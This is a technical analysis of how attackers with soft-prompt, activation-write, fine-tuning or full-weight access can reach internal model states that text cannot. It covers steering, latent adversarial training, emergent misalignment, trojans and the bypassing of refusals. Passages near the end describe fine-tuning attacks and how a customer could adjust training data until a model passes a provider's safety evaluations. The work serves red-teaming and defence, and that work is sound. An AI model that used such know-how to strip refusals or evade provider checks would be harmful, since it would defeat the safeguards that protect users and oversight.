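In most current transformers, each half of a layer first rescales its input, then computes something from the result, and adds that to the residual stream. With LN for the rescaling step and $f$ for the computation (attention or the MLP), the whole step is

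$$g(x) = f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x$$

LN subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their typical size, multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds another. However long $x$ is, the rescaled vector therefore satisfies

$$\lVert \mathrm{LN}(x)\rVert \le \sqrt{d}\,\lVert\gamma\rVert + \lVert\beta\rVert$$

where $d$ is the number of entries and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ hold the learned numbers. Since $f$ is continuous and only ever receives inputs from this limited region, its output can't exceed some maximum length $M$.

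Let $y$ be any target. The attacker wants an $x$ with $g(x)=y$, or equivalently $x = F(x)$, where $F(x) = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. The length of $F(x)$ is at most $\lVert y\rVert + M$, so $F$ maps the ball of radius $R = \lVert y\rVert + M + 1$ into itself. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that a continuous map from a ball into itself has at least one fixed point. So there is an $x^*$ with $x^* = F(x^*)$, and therefore $g(x^*) = y$.

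In one dimension, the argument is easy to check by hand. Take $x/\sqrt{x^2+1}$ as the rescaling step, which always lies between −1 and 1, and let $f$ multiply by −5. For the target $y=3$,

$$F(x) = 3 + \frac{5x}{\sqrt{x^2+1}}$$

Here $M=5$ and $R=9$. At $x=-9$, $F$ is about −1.97, which is greater than $x$. At $x=9$, it is about 7.97, which is less than $x$. Since $F$ is continuous, $F(x)=x$ somewhere in between, at about $x=7.96$. Putting 7.96 into $g$ gives 3.

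The proof works for any continuous $f$ and any continuous, bounded rescaling step. (The idealised LN is undefined when all entries are equal, but real implementations add a small constant that prevents this.) The proof extends to a whole sequence, because the vectors at all $n$ positions can be treated as one long vector, and to a stack of layers, because a composition of surjective functions is surjective. It doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so safety training can't remove surjectivity.

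The theorem requires that the attacker can set the input to any real vector, of any length. It also requires the residual connection, the "$+\,x$" in the formula. In the example, $f$ alone never exceeds 5. Jiang and Haghtalab show that, for a substantial share of possible weights, neither ordinary softmax attention without the rescaling and the residual connection nor a two-layer MLP with ReLU or GeLU activations is surjective. For instance, a ReLU unit never outputs a negative number, so if all the weights leading from the ReLU units to one output entry are positive, that entry can't fall below its bias.

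### Why text and soft prompts give opposite results

Text prompts almost surely can't produce a steered state, but soft prompts can produce any state at the same layer of the same model. These results are compatible because a surjective function is guaranteed to reach every output only if it can receive every input in its domain. Text supplies only finitely many inputs, so it can produce only finitely many outputs. The fixed point $x^*$ exists, but it almost certainly doesn't consist of embeddings of real tokens.

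In the running case, suppose an attacker can set the embedding at every position of the prompt, including the template's markers. Then some soft prompt produces exactly the tester's steered state at the chosen layer, at every position of the prompt. The layers above receive the same input as they do under steering, so the model gives the same probabilities for the first token of its reply.

The guarantee covers only the first token of the reply. The layers below the steered one hold different activations in the two runs, and these affect the next position. The tester also keeps adding the vector during the reply, which the soft prompt can't do. Jiang and Haghtalab prove a related negative result for a model that feeds its own output vector back in as the next input. Each layer can change the vector at a position only by a limited amount, so the second output must lie within a fixed distance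 of the first, and many pairs of outputs are unreachable. Ordinary chat models feed back a token instead of a vector, so neither this result nor the surjectivity theorem covers the rest of their replies. Still, controlling the first token can help an attacker a lot. In an experiment by Mishra and colleagues, forcing one word was enough to get past most refusals.

A soft prompt, like text, can't alter the activations at positions before it, so an attacker has less power if the provider fixes the opening marker. The earlier searches with up to 15 soft vectors may have failed for this kind of reason, or because they got stuck. The proof shows that a suitable input exists but doesn't give an efficient way to find it.

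Jiang and Haghtalab also tested whether such inputs can be found in GPT-2. They used 20 sentences from 2025 newspaper articles, which the model can't have seen in training, and 25 strings of up to 50 random words. For each token, they optimised one input vector for 200 steps, taking about 10 seconds, to make the output at that position match. The search succeeded for all 45 texts. This shows only limited control, because the researchers had to know the whole text in advance and supply a separate, unconstrained vector for every output token. An attacker who already has the harmful text gains little from making a model repeat it.

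*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) studies a harder task, in which a single soft prompt has to produce the right output for many different inputs. The paper constructs a transformer for which some soft prompt can approximate any sufficiently smooth function from input sequences to output sequences. Developers don't train models like this one, which uses the prompt as an index into a huge but finite list of possible functions. For given one-layer transformers, under mild assumptions, the paper also constructs small datasets that no soft prompt of any length can fit. A prompt adds terms to the average that attention computes, but in a single layer it can't change how much attention the request's own tokens receive relative to one another. These limits may constrain an attacker who wants one universal soft prompt, but the attacker can mostly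 avoid them by optimising a new prompt for each request.

Jiang and Haghtalab extend their theorem to a transformer that controls a robot, and suggest that a suitable video clip could induce almost any sequence of movements. But the observations in the proof can again take any real value. Camera pixels have minimum and maximum values, so the theorem doesn't establish that such a clip exists.

### Prefixes at every layer

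With a soft prompt, an attacker can put one layer into any state but can't set the states of two layers independently, because the weights determine everything above the input vectors. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) removes this restriction. It adds a prefix, a short run of extra positions before the text, and sets what attention reads from these positions separately at every layer, without changing the model's weights.

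Attention reads two vectors from each earlier position, the key ($W_K x_j$ in the formula for an attention head) and the value ($W_V x_j$). In GPT-2 Medium, one of the models Li and Liang used, each has 1,024 entries. With 24 layers, an attacker would choose

$$24 \times 2 \times 1{,}024 = 49{,}152$$

numbers per prefix position, 48 times as many as in one embedding vector. Every soft prompt placed at the start corresponds to some prefix, namely the keys and values that it produces on its way up through the layers. Most prefixes don't correspond to any soft prompt. Li and Liang also expected prefixes to be easier to optimise, because the effect of a change doesn't have to travel through the whole stack.

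Prefix-tuning was developed as a substitute for fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers, and its results suggest how much control a prefix gives. A prefix with 0.1% as many trainable numbers as the model has parameters matched full fine-tuning at turning data tables into sentences. At summarising news articles, it scored 35.05 on a standard measure of overlap with human summaries, against 37.25 for fine-tuning. These were harmless tasks on small models, but an attacker could optimise a prefix in the same way to make a model comply with harmful requests.

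A prefix still affects the request only through attention. It can't overwrite the activations at the positions of the request or the reply. An attacker needs to edit activations directly to do that.

### Measuring an edit by its size, position and duration

An attacker with unlimited write access to activations could make any model output nearly any text, regardless of how its developers trained it, by replacing the vector after the last layer at each step. Reachability at this level of access therefore doesn't distinguish a fragile model from a robust one.

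It is more useful to ask how small an edit can be and still change the behaviour. Let $P$ be the set of positions that the attacker may edit at a layer and $\varepsilon$ the greatest length of the edit at each of them. The attacker's reachable set is then

$$R_{\varepsilon,P} = \big\{\, (x_i(s)+\delta_i)_i \;:\; s\in S,\ \lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon \text{ for } i\in P,\ \delta_i=0 \text{ for } i\notin P \,\big\}$$

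With $\varepsilon=0$, the reachable states are those that text produces. As $\varepsilon$ and $P$ grow, this set expands to the whole space. A model that complies after an edit with 5% of the norm of its natural activations is more worrying than one that complies only after an edit with five times their norm. It also matters whether the tester edited a few template tokens once or every position throughout the reply.

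Fort made an early attempt, in 2023, to measure how much control an edit buys. He added optimised vectors to the activations of the first $a$ tokens, directly after the embedding layer, so his attack amounts to a soft prompt. The target was a string of random tokens, and an attack succeeded only if the model's top choices reproduced the string exactly. The longest string that attacks could force about half the time followed a simple rule:

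$$t_{\max} = \kappa\,\frac{f a}{n}$$

Here $f$ is the share of each vector's entries that the attacker may change, $n$ is the number of different texts on which the same edit must work, and $\kappa$ is a constant for each model. For Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, $\kappa$ was about 128. An attacker who edits a quarter of the entries at two positions and needs the same edit to work on four texts could therefore force about 16 tokens.

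The number of output tokens an attacker could force by editing the vector at one position ranged from 24 to 128 across eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It grew roughly in line with the width of the vectors. Forcing one token took 15 to 28 vector entries in seven of the models and 48 in the eighth, Microsoft's Phi-1. In the smallest Pythia model, an attacker who could only replace tokens needed to replace about eight to force one output token, while an attacker who edited vectors needed about 1/24 of a position. Much of this gap arises because a vector holds more information than a token. Per bit, the two attacks were within roughly a factor of two of each other, although Fort's token search was a simple greedy one, and a better method could probably beat it.

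Placing up to 100 ordinary tokens between the edited position and the reply made no visible difference to the edit's effect, and after 2,000 tokens, one edited position still determined about eight output tokens. An edit can therefore keep affecting the output after the attacker loses access, since later positions keep reading from the edited one. Fort limited the number of positions and entries edited but not how far the vectors could move, so his results don't show how small a successful edit can be. Random strings are also a much stricter target than a harmful answer in the model's own words.

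### How steering affects coherence

Large edits can damage the model's answers as well as redirect them. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured both effects in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each question $q$ they prepared two answers, one that shows a trait such as power-seeking ($A_+$) and one that shows its opposite ($A_-$). They then tracked two quantities while increasing the steering strength:

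$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P(A_+\mid q)}{P(A_-\mid q)}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P(A_+\mid q)+P(A_-\mid q)}{1-P(A_+\mid q)-P(A_-\mid q)}$$

Preference rose in a nearly straight line at low strengths, with hardly any change in utility, then levelled off at higher strengths as utility fell. The same happened when the researchers changed some of the model's weights instead of its activations.

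They explain the fall by assuming that natural activations lie close to a curved surface, or manifold, in activation space. The later layers have learned to process states near this surface, and a strong steering vector moves the state away from it. A curve based on this idea fits the measurements very closely, but it has nine adjustable parameters for preference, so this is weak support. The researchers didn't measure the distance to any such surface. Their utility score also drops whenever the model comes to prefer a third answer, even a coherent one.

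*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions, such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers form a loop in the order of the week. They fitted a smooth curve through these averages and moved the model's activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or, as in ordinary steering, in a straight line through the middle of the loop.

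Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the days in order. On the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day. Months, letters and ages gave similar results. These results support the idea that the model's answers become less natural as straight-line steering leaves the region of natural activations. But these tasks have a known and very simple structure, and the states between refusing and complying may not form a similarly simple curve.

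Damage from steering could lead a tester to overestimate the risk, because a model that has stopped refusing but can no longer write a coherent answer isn't much use to an attacker. The tester should check the quality of the answers at the same strength that suppresses refusals, and compare the effect with that of a random vector of equal length. But the damage doesn't protect the model from a capable attacker with write access, who can choose a weaker edit or try to follow the curve. Nearly all states on the curve would still be unreachable through text.

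Models sometimes recover from steering while it is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions. It wrote about standing and sitting, said it had made a mistake, and then gave a much better explanation, though with a stray reference to optics.

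Llama-3.3-70B explicitly corrected itself and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. The other four models, all smaller, did so in less than 1%. None of 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart. These corrections were most common at intermediate steering strengths, because stronger steering made the text incoherent. With an added instruction to notice and stop any drift off topic, Llama-3.3-70B's rate rose to 14.8%.

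The steered model corrects itself partly because it reads its own text. An unsteered model made to continue from an off-topic opening corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did. But the steered model's answers after a correction were better than the preceding on-topic text alone could explain, so something else seems to help it stay on topic.

This recovery is an unreliable defence. Even with the extra instruction, the model failed to recover in about 85% of responses. The experiment also used answers that were obviously off topic, whereas a harmful answer to a harmful request is on topic and may not prompt the model to start again. An attacker who can edit activations could also interfere with recovery. When McKenzie and colleagues switched off 26 internal features associated with it, the rate fell from 3.8% to 2.8%.

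### Training against bounded edits

In latent adversarial training (LAT), the adversary's edits have a maximum length $\varepsilon$. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, state the objective as a contest between the adversary and the model. In the notation used so far, with $x(s_j;\theta)$ for the activations that text $s_j$ produces at the chosen layer, $G_\theta$ for the layers above, $y_j$ for the desired answer and $\mathcal{L}$ for the training loss, it is

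$$\min_\theta \sum_j \max_{\lVert\delta_j\rVert\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(G_\theta(x(s_j;\theta)+\delta_j),\, y_j\big)$$

The inner step looks for the edit $\delta_j$ that does the most harm. It follows the gradient of the loss and shortens the edit whenever it grows longer than $\varepsilon$. The outer step then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the desired answer despite the edit. Casper and colleagues also keep each edited entry between the lowest and highest values that occur naturally in the same batch, to keep the search away from irrelevant states.

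LAT is meant to prevent failures that developers haven't discovered, including new text attacks and trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. A developer can't search all possible prompts for these failures, but may be able to cause them by editing the model's activations, without knowing the prompts. Casper and colleagues explicitly say that they are not defending against an attacker who can edit activations. They also say that real inputs can't produce every internal state, because the step from one layer to the next usually isn't surjective. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem contradicts that reason for most current transformers, but it's still true that text inputs can't produce every internal state.

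The first results varied widely between tasks. One experiment compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training, which alters the input, in an image classifier. It measured the best available trade-offs between accuracy on normal images and accuracy under 18 kinds of attack that neither method had used in training. LAT improved these trade-offs by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. In a text classifier, its advantage was only about 1%. In some configurations, both methods made a language model more susceptible to its trojan.

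Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a more specific goal. Instead of making the desired answer less likely by any means, it tries to make a particular harmful answer $\tilde{y}_j$ more likely:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta_j\rVert\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(G_\theta(x(s_j;\theta)+\delta_j),\, \tilde{y}_j\big)$$

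The adversary edits the residual stream at four layers, each with its own limit, and only at the prompt's positions. Training Llama-3 8B against this adversary, combined with other safety training, made all six text attacks in the study less successful. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%.

LAT also helped remove trojans whose triggers the researchers didn't know. In one model, an automatic safety score for triggered answers started at −12.9. Standard training on preferred and rejected answers raised it to −8.7, and adding LAT raised it to 2.7. LAT also made it somewhat harder to restore dangerous knowledge that the researchers had trained a model to lose. Retraining on just two examples recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it. All these models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

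The choice of $\varepsilon$ limits what LAT can guarantee. Sheshadri and colleagues chose it by trying several values, not by estimating what a real attacker could do. An attacker with unrestricted write access can make edits larger than $\varepsilon$, or edit positions that the adversary never touched in training, such as those in the reply. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, steering still worked on a LAT-trained model, as one would expect if their edits went beyond what the training covered. This result doesn't show that LAT failed at its purpose, which was to stop attacks through the model's ordinary inputs.

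### Who has write access today

Besides people who run an open model themselves, some get write access because of how somebody else has set up a system.

A company that hosts an open model for its staff or customers can configure the server to accept embeddings. vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, has an option for this. Anyone who can send requests to such a server can then write soft prompts, even if they can't log in to the machine or copy the weights. If they can set the embedding at every position, surjectivity lets them reach nearly all the states at a single layer that they could reach by overwriting that layer. They still have to find the right vectors, which is easiest if the company uses an unmodified public model, because they can compute its gradients on their own computers. Private retraining makes the search harder but doesn't shrink the set of reachable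 states.

Retrieval systems look up documents that may help the model answer a question, and some create a similar opening. Most add the documents to the prompt as text, but Fort points to a design that encodes them and passes the resulting vectors directly to the model. Whoever controls that part of the system can write activations, but someone who only plants a document in the collection can't, because the document has to pass through the encoder, as pictures do.

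Hosted services for inspecting and steering models also exist, mostly for research. McKenzie and colleagues used one, Goodfire's Ember API, to find the features connected with recovery in Llama-3.3-70B. Anyone can download that model, so such a service saves an attacker the cost of hardware but doesn't let them produce any state they couldn't otherwise produce. But if a provider offered steering on a closed model, its customers could add vectors to activations that they could previously influence only through text, pictures or sound. The provider would then have to decide which directions and strengths to allow.

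## How fine-tuning access changes the reachable states

A customer who fine-tunes a closed model still sends ordinary text to the fine-tuned model, but its new weights produce different internal states from that text than the original weights would.

Let $\Theta$ be the set of all weights that the customer could get by training. For any one choice of weights $\theta'$, text reaches only a finite set of states, $R_{\text{text}}(\theta')$. But the customer also chooses which copy to train, so their reachable set is the union over all possible copies:

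$$R_{\text{FT}} = \bigcup_{\theta' \in \Theta} R_{\text{text}}(\theta')$$

On a real service this union is still finite, because uploads are limited. Microsoft limits each training file to 512 MB, or about 4 billion bits. A vector in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct takes 32,768 bits, so there would be enough different files to cover every combination of vectors at about 125,000 positions, compared with 67 positions for text prompts. Counting therefore no longer rules out much, although the true number of positions is certainly much lower, since a file has to contain text in a fixed format and many different files would train nearly identical copies.

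Fine-tuning can also change the activation at the first position, which users can't influence when the chat template fixes the first token.

If the tester steers the model by adding the same vector everywhere, some fine-tuned copy behaves exactly as the steered model does. Comparing behavior is more useful than checking for a particular vector, since fine-tuning may also change the later layers.

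### Steering as a change of bias

In many transformers, the last step of an MLP multiplies a vector $a$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a fixed vector $b$, the bias. With $\tilde{x}$ for the residual stream before the MLP, the layer's output is $\tilde{x} + Wa + b$. Steering at this point gives

$$(\tilde{x} + Wa + b) + \lambda v = \tilde{x} + Wa + (b + \lambda v)$$

The right-hand side is what an unsteered model computes if its bias is $b + \lambda v$. This model and the steered one agree at every position of every text, including the reply, and all their other weights are the same. An attacker who can change the weights freely can therefore reproduce the tester's steered model without steering. Every state in the tester's run belongs to $R_{\text{FT}}$, although almost surely none of the steered states belongs to $R_{\text{text}}$ for the original weights.

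The identity doesn't cover a tester who steers only at the template tokens or stops after the first few words, because a bias acts at every position. Some models, including Llama, also have no bias at this step. An attacker who can't add one could approximate it by changing $W$. If there is a vector $u$ for which $u \cdot a$ is close to 1 whatever the text, then

$$(W + \lambda v u^\top)\,a = Wa + \lambda v\,(u \cdot a) \approx Wa + \lambda v$$

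Fine-tuning can also shift a model's internal states on some texts and leave them unchanged on others, which is how trojans work. A fixed steering vector can't do this because it shifts the states by the same amount on every text.

### Restrictions on a service's customers

Customers of a fine-tuning service don't set the weights themselves. If $T$ is the provider's training procedure, $\theta_0$ the original model, $D$ the customer's data and $\eta$ the settings that the customer may choose, the available weights are

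$$\Theta_{\text{service}} = \{\, T(\theta_0, D, \eta) \;:\; D \text{ and } \eta \text{ accepted by the provider} \,\}$$

Customers have a narrow choice of $\eta$. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, they can set the number of passes through the data, the batch size, the learning-rate multiplier and the random seed. Microsoft chooses the training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

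LoRA leaves the original matrix $W$ alone and trains a correction to it, the product of a tall matrix $B$ and a wide matrix $A$:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, the correction has rank at most $r$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 16$, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, and the correction can add to the layer's output in only 16 directions. This excludes most possible weight changes but still allows the approximate bias above, which has rank one. LoRA therefore gives little protection against changes that resemble steering.

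Other fine-tuning methods would restrict customers differently. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 382 methods by the weights each can reach. One method trains only biases, which would limit a customer to something close to fixed steering. Methods that only rotate a weight matrix never change its singular values, however long the training.

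The *Atlas* also proves that repeated training can get around LoRA's limit. If someone merges each correction into the weights before starting a new one, $K$ rounds can reach any change of rank up to $Kr$. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all let customers fine-tune a model that they have already fine-tuned. This loosens the limit only if the provider merges the old correction and starts a new one, rather than continuing to train the old one.

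Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a service in which the customer provides prompts and a function that scores the model's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Because the customer doesn't have to supply answers, an attacker wouldn't need to write any harmful text. But the model would have to produce a harmful or at least partly compliant reply now and then, because otherwise there would be nothing to reward.

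Despite these restrictions, a fine-tuning service can make harmful states much easier to find. The customer can't see gradients, but the provider computes them and uses them to fit the customer's examples. If the examples show a model complying with harmful requests, training adjusts the weights to make compliance more likely. The customer doesn't need to know what the refusal vector is, or even that one exists.

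### Extracting steering vectors from fine-tuned models

The bias identity shows that some weights reproduce fixed steering, but not that ordinary training finds similar weights. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse question, whether steering can reproduce the effects of fine-tuning. It starts from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

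They fine-tuned six open models on insecure code, using LoRA. They then ran 6,000 programming requests through both the original model ($\theta_b$) and the fine-tuned one ($\theta_f$), and averaged the difference in activations at each layer:

$$v^{(l)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|s_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|s_i|} \Big( x_t^{(l)}(s_i;\theta_f) - x_t^{(l)}(s_i;\theta_b) \Big)$$

Finally, they added three times this vector to the original model's activations. In Qwen3.5-27B, they did this at four of the 64 layers, during the prompt and the first three tokens of the reply. For two standard sets of harmful requests, the table gives the share of replies that another model judged both harmful and coherent.

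| Model | StrongREJECT: original | StrongREJECT: fine-tuned | StrongREJECT: steered | HEx-PHI: fine-tuned | HEx-PHI: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 28.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% | 32.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% | 6.7% | 15.3% |
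| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.4% | 8.0% | 34.0% |

Steering produced more harmful replies than fine-tuning in every comparison. In Gemma and Llama, fine-tuning didn't increase harmful replies to StrongREJECT, but steering with the vector extracted from the fine-tuned model did. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, which suggests that a vector's direction matters and not just its magnitude. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also worked on Qwen3.5-27B.

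A few directions seem to account for most of the effect. When Cao and colleagues restricted the vectors for Qwen3.5-27B to a small number of dimensions, the share of harmful replies rose quickly over the first four dimensions and levelled off at ten. They also mention earlier work in which a rank-one LoRA correction was enough to cause emergent misalignment. Both results suggest that a service that allows only LoRA fine-tuning could still move a model in these directions.

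But the steering exaggerated what fine-tuning had done. At strength 1, which corresponds to the average change from fine-tuning, only 0.3% of Qwen3.5-27B's replies were harmful, compared with 19.8% for the fine-tuned model. Even strength 1 probably overstates the change, because the additions at the four steered layers accumulate in the residual stream. So the average shift alone explains little of the fine-tuned model's behaviour. Much of that behaviour may come from shifts that depend on the text, or from changes later in the reply, after the steering had stopped.

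The rate of harmful replies also depended heavily on the strength. It peaked at 37.4% at strength 2.5 and fell to 12.8% at strength 3. At strength 5 there were no harmful replies, but only because the model had become incoherent, with just 4 of 313 replies passing the coherence test. The main comparison found 23.3% at strength 3, so the two experiments probably differed in some other setting.

Steering reproduced some of fine-tuning's effects better than others. The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B often put code into harmful answers that had nothing to do with programming. On StrongREJECT, a judge scored this unrequested code at 40.3 out of 100 for the fine-tuned model and 11.4 for the steered model.

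For the running case, the study is indirect but encouraging evidence for an attacker. Training on ordinary-looking data moved activations in directions that, with enough strength, lead to harmful answers. The study does not establish whether a customer could train a copy whose activations move as far as the tester's steering moves them. Longer training seems to help, since vectors from three passes through the data worked better than vectors from one.

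### Limits of prompting that weight changes overcome

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) give a simple case in which no prompt they tried could do what fine-tuning does. Access to a fine-tuning service would matter less if a good enough prompt could always do the same.

They trained small networks to predict coin flips. Each training sequence came from a new coin, whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood. A network that learns this task perfectly treats a prompt as flips it has already seen. After a prompt with $h$ heads and $t$ tails, followed by $n$ real flips of which $k$ are heads, it predicts heads with probability

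$$\frac{1 + h + k}{2 + h + t + n}$$

The new task used only two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and one with 80%, equally likely to be chosen. The table compares the best possible predictions for this task with the original network's, without a prompt and with a prompt of three heads and three tails.

| Real flips so far | Best prediction for two coins | Original network, no prompt | Original network, balanced prompt |
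|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 2 heads | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 10 heads | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 20 heads | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The best predictor quickly learns which coin it has, and its estimate never goes above 0.80. Without a prompt, the original network learns almost as quickly, but its estimate rises past 0.80. A balanced prompt slows its learning from the start, and the estimate still goes too high after enough heads. An unbalanced prompt would make the estimate wrong before the first flip. A prompt can make the network more certain about a single value, but it can't restrict the network to exactly two possibilities.

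This argument covers prompts made of real tokens. Soft prompts can put the network into states that no sequence of flips produces. They improved its predictions, but neither 6 nor 25 soft vectors achieved the best possible score. Retraining all the weights achieved it, as did LoRA in the transformer. When the new task was a single coin with a 20% chance of heads, a soft prompt of six vectors was enough to achieve the best possible score, but none of the 64 possible prompts of six real flips was.

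Genewein and colleagues used one-layer networks with a two-symbol vocabulary, and they acknowledge that nobody knows exactly what a large model's training data covers. A better soft prompt may also exist. Still, the example adds a concrete case to the limits that Yu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues proved for a single prompt that must serve many inputs.

Getting past refusals is usually easier because the model can already write the harmful answer, and prompts can often elicit it. Genewein and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which trained prefixes could elicit skills that a model already had but couldn't teach it new ones. So the additional states that fine-tuning can reach probably matter most when an attacker wants to add knowledge, plant a trojan or restore something that developers have removed. For example, Che and colleagues reversed unlearning within 16 training steps.

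### Attacks through fine-tuning services

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on about ten harmful examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service was enough to weaken its refusals. They also found that fine-tuning could weaken safety training when the customer meant no harm.

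OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model used in that result, and its fine-tuned versions. But OpenAI and Microsoft both still accept as few as ten examples for fine-tuning. Microsoft tells customers that so few examples won't noticeably influence a model's responses. That is sensible advice for teaching a model a new task, but the 2023 result suggests that weakening refusals can take far fewer examples.

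*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys more recent attacks and tests some of them on open models. Even harmless training examples weakened the safety training of some chat models, so a provider can't rely only on removing harmful examples from the data. Defences designed for one stage, such as before or during training, seldom worked against attacks at another.

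Some older attacks did worse on newer models. Those that edit weights directly had less effect than on the models they were developed for. Another attack plants a trojan in one language and relies on it to work in others. Earlier research reported almost perfect transfer between languages in larger models, but the attack failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The survey's tests are weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed on a commercial service, where the provider controls the training and checks the result.

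The survey also distinguishes the customer of a fine-tuning service from someone who slips harmful examples into another person's training data. The second attacker controls only part of $D$ and none of the settings, so they can reach fewer sets of weights. But they may do more damage, because poisoning a company's data changes the model its users rely on, while a malicious customer changes only their own copy.

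### Provider safeguards

OpenAI tests every finished model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories, including advice on illegal acts, threats, propaganda and instructions for self-harm. If too many test replies in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model. With $f_c(\theta')$ for the share of failures in category $c$ and $\tau_c$ for the highest share that OpenAI accepts, the customer can use only the weights in

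$$\Theta_{\text{deployed}} = \{\, \theta' \in \Theta_{\text{service}} \;:\; f_c(\theta') \le \tau_c \text{ for all 13 categories} \,\}$$

This should catch a copy that has simply stopped refusing. It is less likely to catch a trojan, because the model would behave normally unless a test prompt happened to contain the trigger. The limits also apply to each category as a whole, so a copy that fails on only one narrow subject might pass.

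OpenAI tells customers which categories of its safety tests their model failed, so they can improve their data. An attacker gets the same information and could adjust the training examples until the model passes. Each attempt requires a training job, though, and a series of failed tests might draw attention to the account.

Microsoft also runs safety evaluations. If a customer pauses a training job on an OpenAI model, for example, the partly trained version becomes available only after the evaluations are complete. Otherwise an attacker could avoid the final evaluation by stopping the job early.

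Checks on the training data are harder to assess. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention screening the data for harmful content, although the company may still do so. Microsoft describes automatic checks of uploaded files' format, encoding and size. Screening for content would catch crude attacks such as the one from 2023, but not harmless examples that accidentally weaken refusals.

### Models that customers can fine-tune now

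OpenAI offers supervised fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies the answers, for GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions, according to its guide. It plans to shut down the nano version in October 2026 and the other two, along with all their fine-tuned copies, on January 14, 2027, eight days after the last remaining customers lose the ability to start new training jobs. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running.

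Google is still adding models that customers can fine-tune. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on November 20, 2026. Customers can also fine-tune two older models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on scored replies. Google released several Gemini 4 models in November but didn't mention fine-tuning in the announcements, so customers probably can't fine-tune them yet.

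Microsoft still offers fine-tuning for some OpenAI models. In February 2026, it announced on its blog that current customers could continue to train GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Microsoft's guide also lists the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, an older reasoning model. In May, Microsoft moved fine-tuning of GPT-5 from a private preview to "gated" general availability, which presumably means that customers need approval. Customers train GPT-5 by providing a way to score its replies instead of example answers.

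None of these services covers GPT-6 or, apparently, Gemini 4. For those models, a defender can give less weight to attackers who fine-tune through a provider, until the provider offers the option. The risk is more immediate for a company that still builds products on GPT-4.1 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Microsoft also fine-tunes open models for its customers, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but its safeguards on these models can do little to stop a determined attacker, who could download the same weights and train them without any checks.

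## What full possession of the weights adds

Someone who has a copy of a model's weights has every kind of read and write access at once. They can combine them, for example by computing a steering vector, building it into the weights, and then searching for prompts that work on the altered model. Nobody limits the number of attempts or records them.

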